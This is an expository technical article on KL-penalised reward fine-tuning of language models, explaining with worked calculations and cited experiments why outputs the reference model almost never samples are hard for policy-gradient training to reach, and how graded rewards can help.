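# Outputs the reference model almost never samples: what reward fine-tuning fails to reach and how policies drift there anyway

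## The fine-tuning objective, its ideal solution and the samples that training sees

Given a prompt, a language model produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The probability of the whole reply is the product of its token probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. One common kind of fine-tuning uses a reward, a number that rates an output, and adjusts the model to make highly rated outputs more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works this way, as does much of the training of models that solve mathematics and programming problems.

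Fine-tuning starts from the reference model, written π_ref. The model being trained is the policy, written π, and it is identical to π_ref at the first step. Here, a policy is a probability distribution over complete outputs y for each prompt.

The reward r(y) can come from a person, a program or another network. A reward model is a network trained, usually on people's choices between pairs of replies, to predict how good a reply is. When answers can be checked, a program can score them by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. An outcome reward rates only the finished output, while a process reward rates each intermediate step, such as each line of a calculation.

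### The objective

Fine-tuning on reward alone has an awkward optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring output, or on the few that tie for best. This would be so even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. A model that gives one reply to every request for a poem is not what anyone wanted, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

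J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E_π means the average over outputs drawn from the policy. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref and leaves it less room to increase reward. Some papers put 1/β in front of the penalty instead, in which case a large β means a weak penalty. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same objective covers human preferences and checkable answers; only the source of r differs.

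### The exponential tilt

This objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes a few lines. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescaling so that everything sums to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Put this expression for r(y) into the objective. The terms in log π_ref(y) cancel, and what remains is

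J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique maximiser, and maximising the objective is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π*). π* is the exponential tilt of the reference model.

Two features of the tilt matter for rare outputs. For any two outputs with non-zero reference probability,

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]·exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

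If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the outputs keep their original probability ratio. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses this property as its benchmark for ideal reinforcement learning. The tilt multiplies the probability of a one-in-a-billion correct answer by the same factor as that of a common correct answer with the same reward.

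The other feature is that multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, work through a case with two non-overlapping groups of outputs, "old" and "new", and a constant reward within each group. The tilt changes the groups' shares but not the distribution inside each group, and a group that starts with a share of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

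When β is small, the penalty does little to keep rare outputs rare. Suppose a policy matches π* except that it omits one output, which has probability m under π*. By the identity above, the policy falls short of the maximum by β·log(1/(1 − m)), which is about 0.69β when m is one half. Omitting an output therefore lowers the objective appreciably whenever the tilt would have made that output common. If such an output still stays rare, the reason must be how training searches for π*.

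Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction in Bayesian terms. They treat π_ref as a prior, exp(r(y)/β) as evidence and π* as the posterior, and they separate choosing a target from approximating it. A faulty reward makes the target itself wrong, while a search that misses outputs leaves the policy short of the target, even if the target is good.

### How training approximates the tilt

Nobody can compute π* by listing outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are roughly 10^470 possible replies of exactly 100 tokens. Practical methods therefore sample, and the mathematics that allows this is short. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the network's weights is Σ_y r(y)·∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y), this sum equals

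E_π[r(y)·∇log π(y)]

which is an average over the policy's own outputs, and a batch of samples can estimate an average.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting loop. The policy generates several outputs for a prompt, called rollouts, and the reward function scores them. The training code subtracts a baseline, such as the mean reward of the group, from each score to get the rollout's advantage, A(y). It then moves the weights along the average of A(y)·∇log π(y), which raises the probability of rollouts that score above the baseline and lowers the probability of the rest. After one or a few such steps, it discards the batch and samples again from the updated policy. A baseline that does not depend on the rollout being scored makes the gradient estimate less noisy without biasing it, because E_π[∇log π(y)] = Σ_y ∇π(y), which is zero because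 the probabilities always sum to one.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are variations on this loop, and neither optimises J(π) exactly. PPO estimates the baseline with a second network and stops rewarding changes to a token's probability once it has moved more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline and, in its original form, divides each reward's difference from that mean by the group's standard deviation (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

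The penalty also varies. Some implementations subtract β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward, others add a separate term to the loss, and Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models now omit it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues defend the tilt as a model of runs without a penalty because training starts at the reference model and rarely continues to convergence, so the policy usually stays near that model. That is reasonable, but the tilt is then an idealisation of those runs, and there is no particular β to put into the formula.

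The expectation E_π is taken over the current policy's outputs, so each output's weight in the exact gradient is its current probability. An excellent answer with probability 10⁻⁹ contributes a billionth of its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. Training estimates the gradient from samples, so this answer contributes nothing until the policy samples it. When every rollout in a group fails, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

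The vector ∇log π(y) is a change to the network's weights, which determine the probabilities of all outputs. An update that makes one sampled reply more likely will therefore generally also shift the probabilities of unsampled replies, without using any scores for them.

### Three meanings of "never sampled"

When people say that a model "never" produces an output, they can mean quite different things, and what training can do about it depends on which they mean.

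The strictest meaning of "never samples" is a probability of exactly zero. A language model turns its internal scores into token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Exponentials of finite numbers are positive, so every token has positive probability, and so does every finite reply that the generation rules permit, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Invisible Leash*. A probability is exactly zero only when something outside the softmax sets it to zero. Developers may mask certain tokens, or they may truncate the distribution when sampling, for instance by keeping only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. An output that needs a truncated token is unreachable under that sampler, although the model still gives it a positive probability.

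Much more often, "never" means that the probability is too small for the number of samples anyone draws. Small probabilities come easily because they multiply: a reply of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. That figure alone is no cause for alarm, since almost any long reply is individually improbable. What counts is the total probability p of all outputs of the relevant kind, say every wording of a correct solution. The chance of at least one hit in n independent samples is

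1 − (1 − p)^n

which is close to np when np is small. At p = 1/10,000, a thousand samples give a 9.5 per cent chance of a hit, and it takes about 30,000 to bring the chance to 95 per cent. Outputs likely enough to turn up within a stated number of samples form the model's practical support. It depends on the budget, and training can enlarge it by raising small probabilities even though no probability was ever zero.

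The same formula gives an upper limit on p when n samples contain no hit. The largest p that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives very nearly 3/n for n above about 30. In an example from Wu and colleagues, 8,192 failures in a row bound the success probability at about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. The true probability could be far lower. An output with p = 1/10,000 would be absent from 44 per cent of such batches, and a batch with no hits can't distinguish it from an output with p = 10⁻³⁰.

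Training often draws far fewer samples per prompt than evaluation does. In one experiment, Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, to find paths through 16,000 graphs. They used 16 graphs per step and four rollouts per graph for 1,000 steps, enough to visit each graph about once. By the exact formula, four failures on a graph rule out only success probabilities above 53 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Such runs work because learning on one prompt can help with another. But the chance of sampling a rare output depends on how many rollouts it could appear in, and for an output specific to one prompt that number may be tiny.

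The remaining meaning concerns whether an output, or anything like it, was in a fixed dataset of examples collected and labelled before training began. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a toy case in which bad outputs have a total probability ε under the starting model, spread evenly over K varieties. A set of n labelled samples misses any given variety with probability (1 − ε/K)^n. With ε = 0.01, K = 1,000 and n = 1,000, the samples miss about 990 of the 1,000 varieties on average.

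The same arithmetic applies to a labeled dataset as to a sampling budget, but the consequences differ because the dataset stays fixed while the policy changes. An output missing from the labeled data can later become common in rollouts, and the reward model must then score it without having trained on anything similar. Datasets can also come from other models or human writers, so they may lack outputs that the policy commonly produces.

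Researchers studying reasoning models usually measure practical support with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is correct. If each sample is correct with probability s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k, and a benchmark reports the average over its questions. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model answers correctly, while pass@k at a large k measures how many questions it can answer correctly within k attempts. The two can move in opposite directions during training.

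The ideal solution multiplies the probabilities of rare and common outputs alike. Actual training uses only the outputs it samples, but it changes weights that all outputs share. This raises the questions of what happens to an output that would earn a high reward but that the reference model almost never samples, and what changes the probability of outputs that nobody has scored.

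## A policy with two outputs, worked by hand

The smallest example in which the ideal solution and the result of actual training differ has one prompt and two possible outputs. The reference model gives the rare output a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the common output the rest. The rare output has a reward of 1, the common output has a reward of 0, and β is 0.04.

The exponential tilt multiplies the odds of the rare output (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) by e^(1/β), which here is e²⁵, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁰. This raises the odds from one to a billion to 72 to 1, a probability of about 98.6 per cent. The expected reward is then 0.986 and the penalty 0.815, so the objective is about 0.17, compared with practically zero at the reference model. A policy that maximised the objective would produce the rare output nearly every time, but a million rollouts from the reference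 model have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing it even once.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, writes the tilt in closed form for any reward that is either 0 or 1. If the reference model gives rewarded outputs a total probability A₁ and the others A₀, the tilt's success rate is

μ = A₁e^(1/β) / (A₀ + A₁e^(1/β))

For a rare output, this rate changes abruptly with β. In the example it is about 2 in 100,000 at β = 0.1, 33 per cent at 0.05 and 98.6 per cent at 0.04. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) gives 0.001 as a typical value in practice. At that value the multiplier is e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, and the tilt would make even an output of probability 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ almost certain, though no training run could find such an output by sampling.

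### Following the exact gradient

To see how much of the trouble comes from sampling, suppose first that the training code could compute the gradient exactly. Give the policy a single adjustable number u, the logit, and let the probability of the rare output be p = σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Then u is the logarithm of the odds, and it starts at u₀ = −20.7. The objective is

J = p − β[p·log(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

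where p₀ is 10⁻⁹. The derivative of the bracket with respect to p is log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀)), which is simply u − u₀. The derivative of p with respect to u is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two parts gives

dJ/du = p(1 − p)(1 − β(u − u₀))

The last factor is zero at the tilt, where u = u₀ + 1/β = 4.28 and p is 98.6 per cent. The gradient is positive at every lower value of u, so a policy that starts at the reference model moves towards the tilt without meeting a local maximum on the way.

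The climb is extremely slow at first, because the factor p(1 − p) is about 10⁻⁹. Let u change continuously at the rate dJ/du, and measure time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, which is one of the conventions in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) for treating small updates as steps of a differential equation. Leave out the penalty for a moment. While p is small, dp/dt is approximately p², and the solution is

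1/p(t) = 1/p₀ − t

So p stays tiny until t approaches 1/p₀, a billion units, and then rises very quickly. The first doubling, from 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁹, takes half of that time, and p reaches only 10⁻⁸ after nine tenths of it. With the penalty restored, p reaches one half after about 1.04 billion units, which is over ten billion updates at a learning rate of 0.1.

This wait depends partly on how the code uses the gradient. In this example, the natural gradient method would divide out the factor p(1 − p), so u would rise at the rate 1 − β(u − u₀) and p would reach one half after only 44 units. But this requires the exact gradient. If the code estimates the reward gradient from a group with no rare output, the estimate is zero, and dividing it by a small number still gives zero.

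A single lucky rollout would not make the rare output common either. With groups of eight, a learning rate of 1 and advantages equal to the reward minus the group mean, one success in a group adds 7/64 to u, which raises the output's probability by about 12 per cent, to 1.12 × 10⁻⁹. Ignoring the penalty, the expected number of rollouts needed to make the output common is nearly ten billion. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, helps a little, but only in groups that contain a success. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that this enlarges the advantage of a rare success, which becomes √((1 − p)/p), where p is the success rate in the group. For one success in eight that is √7, about 2.6, and the same group would raise the rare output's probability by 39 per cent.

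### Many outputs, each with its own logit

With more than two outputs, give each output j its own logit z_j and let the softmax turn the logits into probabilities π_j. The log-probability of a sampled output y is z_y minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. Its derivative with respect to z_j is therefore 1[j = y] − π_j, where 1[j = y] equals 1 for the sampled output and 0 for all others. One update with learning rate η and advantage A changes the logits by

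Δz_j = ηA(1[j = y] − π_j)

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule, without the KL penalty, to study how training moves probability between outputs. For an unsampled output, the change is −ηAπ_j, which doesn't depend on that output's own reward and approaches zero as π_j does.

The probability of an unsampled output can still move, because all probabilities must sum to one. Suppose two common outputs have probabilities of almost exactly 0.6 and 0.4, and a third has probability 10⁻⁹. Let η be 0.1 and A be 0.5. If the policy samples the output at 0.6, the update lowers the rare output's probability by about 0.4 per cent of its value. If the policy samples the output at 0.4, the same advantage raises the rare output's probability by about 0.6 per cent. This second case is an exception to Yao and colleagues' statement that a positive update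 lowers the probability of every other output. In both cases, the probabilities of all outputs near 10⁻⁹ change by almost the same percentage, regardless of the outputs' quality.

With separate logits, punishing wrong answers does little to push probability towards a rare right one. If the output at 0.4 receives an advantage of −0.5, it loses about 0.014 of probability, the output at 0.6 gains practically all of it, and the rare output falls slightly. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, call this a squeeze effect, in which a penalty on a less likely token mostly benefits the most likely one. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, likewise conclude that the removed probability goes mainly to the remaining dominant tokens.

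By a theorem of Yao and colleagues, the expected change in output j's logit over the policy's samples is ηπ_j(r_j − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's mean reward. A rare output is therefore also harder to reinforce when some common output is fairly good. As the policy shifts towards the common output, r̄ rises and the rare output's advantage, r_j − r̄, shrinks. If the rare output earns 1 and the common one 0.9, the advantage falls from nearly 1 to about 0.1 once the common output dominates.

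Yao and colleagues simulated a case with three outputs, drawing two samples per step. The known good output gained probability first, while the better but unlikely one barely changed. Later, the policy occasionally sampled the better output, which then gained probability at the expense of the known good one. They infer that long training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. That is plausible for outputs the policy occasionally samples, but the simulation gives no reason to expect an output with probability 10⁻⁹ to recover within any ordinary run.

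This competition persists even with exact gradients. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting policies for a choice among three actions. When the policy starts with 5 per cent on the best action and 1 per cent on the second best, it comes close to the optimum within 100 iterations. When those two probabilities are swapped, it moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 iterations to get away. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) shows that in decision problems with a chain of states, the logit of the best action falls for a long initial period while worse actions gain. For choosing among reasoning patterns without a KL penalty, Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the escape time. This bound can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer relative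 to the others, but the actual escape may come much sooner.

### When every rollout fails

In the two-output example, a group of eight rollouts nearly always contains only the common output, so every advantage is zero and there is no reward gradient. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that this happens in any group with equal rewards, and gives the probability that all G rollouts in a group fail as (1 − p)^G. In this example, every rollout fails in all but eight in a billion groups.

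The update would still be close to zero with a different baseline from GRPO's. Suppose a separate network estimates the baseline, as in PPO, and wrongly predicts a reward of 0.1. Each common output then has an advantage of −0.1. Since the derivative of log(1 − p) with respect to u is −p, the update raises u by only 10⁻¹⁰ times the learning rate.

The penalty adds −β·p(1 − p)(u − u₀) to the gradient for u, which is zero at the start because u equals u₀. The same holds with many outputs, because the gradient of the KL divergence weights each output by log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and these log-ratios are all zero while π equals π_ref. A run on this one prompt that produces only all-fail groups therefore leaves the policy unchanged. The penalty acts if updates on other prompts have already moved the policy. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) notes that the GRPO objective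 for an equal-reward group reduces to its KL term, and that term pushes the policy back toward the reference model, which rarely samples the output.

*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts at a programming problem that show how much information an all-or-nothing reward can discard. Four attempts reached the 8,192-token limit without calling the code interpreter, and a fifth stopped after one failed call. The other three used the interpreter until they reached the turn limit and settled on a faulty algorithm. All eight scored zero, and the GRPO gradient was zero. A programmer would probably call the last three closer to a solution, and graded rewards can give such attempts different scores.

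All-fail groups are common in practice. In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight rollouts per problem. The share of problems on which all eight failed peaked near 95 per cent early in training and later fell to around 20 per cent, so many of those problems had been within reach. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, because at 95 per cent confidence they rule out only success probabilities above about 31 per cent.

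### A starting probability of one in a thousand

Repeating the calculation with p₀ = 10⁻³ and the same β shows that the ideal solution here depends little on how rare the output is, but training depends on it a lot.

| | p₀ = 10⁻⁹ | p₀ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the tilt | 98.6% | over 99.9999% |
| Chance of a hit in a million rollouts | 0.1% | practically 100% |
| Rollouts for a 95% chance of a hit | about 3 billion | about 3,000 |
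| Time for the exact gradient to reach p = ½ | about 1.04 billion units | about 1,060 units |

At a probability of one in a thousand, 99.2 per cent of groups of eight contain no successes. But a million rollouts at that rate contain about a thousand successes, and each one makes the next more likely. With the earlier settings (groups of eight, a learning rate of 1, no division by the standard deviation), the output becomes common after roughly 10,000 rollouts. So training can easily reach an output even when hundreds of consecutive samples don't contain it.

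### More samples, a higher temperature, a smaller penalty

Drawing more samples addresses the problem directly, but the number needed grows in proportion to 1/p. Li and colleagues calculate that a problem with a 1 per cent success rate needs 100 rollouts on average before a group contains both a success and a failure, and 229 for a 90 per cent chance. Their method moves rollouts from problems the model already solves reliably to harder ones, giving some as many as 93, and improves average scores by 2 to 4 points without extra computing. At p = 10⁻³, 93 rollouts have about a 9 per cent chance of producing at least one success. At 10⁻⁹ the chance is about one in ten million, which is too low for any plausible reallocation to overcome.

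Raising the temperature flattens the sampling distribution, because the sampler divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax. Here, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds and raises the rare output's probability from 10⁻⁹ to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so a million rollouts contain about 32 hits. If the training code corrects for having sampled from a different distribution, it multiplies each hit's weight by the original probability divided by the raised one, which is also about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the average update is as small as before. Without the correction, the escape time falls to roughly 60,000 units, but the updates no longer follow the gradient of the original objective.

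The two-output example also makes raising the temperature look more effective than it is, because all the probability the common output loses goes to the correct one. Suppose the common output has probability 0.9 and 100 million other outputs share the rest equally, at 10⁻⁹ each, with only one of them correct. At a temperature of 2, the correct output's probability rises only to 10⁻⁸, while the common output's falls to 0.03 per cent, and nearly every rollout is some other wrong answer.

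Peng and colleagues found a similar drawback with an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability more evenly. Their toy problem had six rewarded sequences of three actions. Plain GRPO converged to one of the six. Adding the bonus recovered all six but also put probability on useless actions, and accuracy fell to 48 per cent.

A smaller β does not help with sampling. At the reference model u equals u₀, so the term containing β is zero and the first update is the same for every β. Removing the penalty shortens the exact-gradient wait only from about 1.04 billion units to 1 billion. A smaller β does change the target of training, because it gives the rare output a larger share under the tilt. Dymetman warns that when the network cannot represent the tilt exactly, pressure towards a very small β can concentrate the policy on a few rewarded outputs.

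Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a more general limit for algorithms that can obtain outputs only by sampling from a model. For the hardest problems in the family they study, the number of samples needed to come close to the best value of the KL-penalised objective is at least on the order of the smaller of two quantities: the largest ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y), and e^(R/β), where R is the maximum reward. In the example these are about 10⁹ and 7 × 10¹⁰, so the bound is about a billion samples and stays there if β is lowered. Raising β to 0.1 would cut the bound to about 22,000, but only because the optimal policy would then give the rare output a probability of about 2 in 100,000.

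The same objective is easy to optimise when an algorithm can choose outputs from a list. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse a method that adds a bonus to each option's estimated reward, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less often, and then samples from the tilt of the resulting estimates. In the two-output example, with a million planned rollouts, a 5 per cent allowance for error and noiseless rewards, their formula gives the rare output a probability of about one half after some 1,200 draws of the common one. But the method's guarantee weakens as the number of options grows, and it needs a separate count for every option, which is impossible to keep for all the replies a language model might write.

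*Max Out GRPO Signal* instead makes the rare output more likely by supplying the beginning of a reference solution and letting the policy write the rest. If a probability of 10⁻⁹ came from nine successive choices, each with a one-in-ten chance of being right, supplying the first six would raise it to 10⁻³. The method adjusts the length of this prefix so that the policy succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. The policy can then learn from many problems on which it had always failed, but each problem must already have a solution.

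## A film quotation and a factory puzzle that the model does not produce

When there is no worked solution to train on, training can instead use a graded reward, which gives partial credit to outputs close to the target and needs only a way to measure closeness. Two groups of researchers have compared graded and all-or-nothing rewards on targets that the starting model produced rarely or never. The targets were an exact film quotation and a family of puzzles about sorting robots in a factory.

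### The quotation under an all-or-nothing reward

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained four open Qwen models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to write "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". A reply containing this exact string earned a reward of 1, minus up to 0.5 for extra text. Any other reply earned 0.

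Before the reward training, they made two altered copies of each model by supervised training, which adjusts a model on fixed example texts. For the raised copy, one example in five was the target and the rest were other film quotations. For the suppressed copy, they reversed the usual training objective to make the target less likely. They measured how often each version produced the target in 10,000 samples before reward training and 10,000 after.

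| Model | Raised copy | Unmodified model | Suppressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Every version that started with a success rate above 3 per cent finished above 92 per cent, while the versions that started with no successes finished with none. By the 3/n rule, a count of zero only implies a success rate below about 0.03 per cent.

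The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2-1.5B fall in between, and their results fit the two-output calculation closely. That calculation assumes an exact gradient and no penalty, and in it 1/p falls by one for every unit of training time while p is small. For Qwen3-1.7B, 1/p fell from 208 to 10, a drop of 198. The same drop would take Qwen2-1.5B from 323 to 125, or a success rate of 0.80 per cent, and the measured rate was 0.71. Qwen2-7B started with 1/p at only 28, so it should have finished long before the others, and its success rate did rise rapidly after a plateau of about 40 steps. A version starting at a success rate of 0.03 per cent would hardly have improved. These are different models and their real updates are noisier than the calculation assumes, so the agreement is probably partly luck.

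Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely under this reward, which seems too harsh given that the rate rose twentyfold. If the calculation is even roughly right, the run was 95 per cent of the way through the wait and stopped just before the rate would have risen steeply.

### Partial credit for similar strings

The graded version of the task uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The reward is 1 − D/n, where D is the edit distance between the reply and the target, and n is the length of the longer of the two.

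With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8 per cent, compared with 10.0 per cent under the all-or-nothing reward, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0 per cent, compared with 0.71 per cent. Qwen2-7B exceeded 98 per cent with either reward. The unmodified Qwen3-8B and all the suppressed copies stayed at zero.

The formula may explain why Qwen3-1.7B stopped near one half. The target is 68 characters long and omits the apostrophe in "youre". A reply that includes the apostrophe is one edit away and scores 0.986. A policy that always makes this mistake can gain only 0.014 by correcting it, whereas it would gain 1 under the all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues give much the same explanation for a raised copy that did worse with the graded reward than with the all-or-nothing reward.

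Long replies earn little reward even when they are nearly right. A reply of 680 characters that contains the whole quotation earns 0.1, because reaching the target requires 612 deletions. A model that begins with long answers must first learn to shorten them, and until then differences in reward depend little on the wording. This might be part of why Qwen3-8B never began to improve.

### A competition problem with five milestones

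The same researchers ran a second test on a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary-school students. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117, and counting that pair twice gives 118.

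For the graded reward, another 32-billion-parameter language model checked each solution for five milestones. Setting up the algebra was worth 0.05, and later milestones were worth more, up to 0.25 for subtracting the overlap. The five milestones totalled 0.6. An answer of 118 also earned 0.6, and the correct answer earned 1. Replies lost credit for repetitive reasoning or for not using the required answer format.

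Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this one problem and measured success with 128 samples per version:

| Version | Before | After all-or-nothing reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised copy | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified model | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Suppressed copy | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, the unmodified model went from about five correct answers in 128 to thirteen, and much of that gain could be chance. The gain under the graded reward is far too large for chance to explain much of it.

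Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour to which the starting model gives almost no probability. But training succeeded only on targets that the model already produced. The model produced the quotation in 0.48 per cent of samples, so about 620 rollouts have a 95 per cent chance of including it. For the AIME answer, at 3.92 per cent, 75 rollouts are enough. An ordinary training run can therefore be expected to sample both. The versions with no observed successes are the real test of the claim, and they failed under both rewards. The experiments show that partial credit can greatly speed up the learning of a rare output, but not that it can teach one the model never samples.

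The suppressed copy on the AIME problem comes closest to testing how much partial credit can help. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most a reply can earn without answering 117, while its exact success rate stayed at zero. The model had apparently learned all it could from the milestones, and only the answer remained, which the earlier training had made improbable. Once every rollout in a group earns 0.6, the advantages are zero again.

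### From no successes in 128 attempts to nearly all

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give better evidence for the stronger claim in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They built DELTA, a collection of artificial programming problems grouped into families by the skill they require. Several families use the rules of Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which robots carry tapes of coloured symbols through a factory. Programs use two kinds of component. A puller removes the first symbol from the tape and sends the robot down a route that depends on the symbol's colour, and a painter adds a symbol to the end. The researchers invented the text format for these programs, so a model is unlikely to have been trained on it.

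In the HAS family, the program must accept exactly those tapes that contain a given run of symbols, such as BRRR (one blue and three reds). One failed attempt by the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, used four states to follow the four symbols but rejected the robot at the first symbol that did not fit, so it recognised BRRR only at the beginning of a tape. After training, the model wrote a program that returned to an earlier state and kept scanning when a match failed, with extra components to handle yellow and green.

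The starting model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If that test covered the 100 puzzles that the researchers held back from training, the model failed 12,800 times, which puts its average success rate below about 0.023 per cent. Sun and colleagues then trained it on 742 other puzzles from the family in three ways.

When the reward was all-or-nothing from the start, every group failed and training stalled. None of the runs had a KL penalty that could have held the policy back.

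Another run also failed when judged by complete solutions. The reward in this run was the share of tests that a program passed. It rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test.

The successful run used the second reward as a warm-up, then switched to the first. For about 450 steps after the switch, the share of complete solutions stayed below 1 per cent. It then rose sharply, and the final model solved nearly all the puzzles in the family. Sun and colleagues saw the same plateau and rise when they trained a different model, Nemotron-14B, on these puzzles.

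### What happens during 450 slow steps

Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts per puzzle, or 768 rollouts. At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, that yields 0.077 successes per step, or about one every 13 steps. If the rate stayed constant, 450 steps would produce about 346,000 rollouts and 35 successes. Almost every success would be the only one in its group of 16 rollouts.

The true number is uncertain. The success rate was at most 0.01 per cent in the run that used partial credit alone, but for the plateau after the switch the researchers say only that it was below 1 per cent. At 1 per cent there would be nearly eight successes per step. Still, the calculation shows that a curve can look flat at zero while training receives occasional successes.

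Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how many such successes a run needs. They trained very small language models from scratch on text games in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes only a hammer works. A good player switches tools after a couple of failures. They used the starting model's probabilities to compute how many groups of attempts should contain at least one successful switch over the whole run. One run in ten learned to switch when this expected number was about 10, half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80.

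Learning the switch depends on how many groups contain a success, since a second success in the same group adds little. With the total number of attempts fixed, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch when the groups had 4 or 16 attempts, but only 1 of 10 did when they had 256. None of 90 runs learned the rarest switches, and training removed a quarter to a half of their already small probability because it kept rewarding the key. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no earlier run had learned.

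The number 35 appears in both calculations by coincidence and shouldn't be taken as confirmation. The models in the text games had at most 85 million parameters, the threshold moved with the learning rate and other settings, and the 0.01 per cent for Manufactoria is only an upper bound. Still, the comparison makes it plausible that a few dozen successes could start a run like the one on the factory puzzles.

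Thirty-five successes would cover fewer than one in twenty of the 742 training puzzles, so the model can't have learned each puzzle separately. But the same few changes to a scanning program solve all of them, so what the model learns on some puzzles can transfer to the rest. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observed this kind of transfer. Their games had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, and most runs learned to switch to an alternative tool either on all nine rules or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

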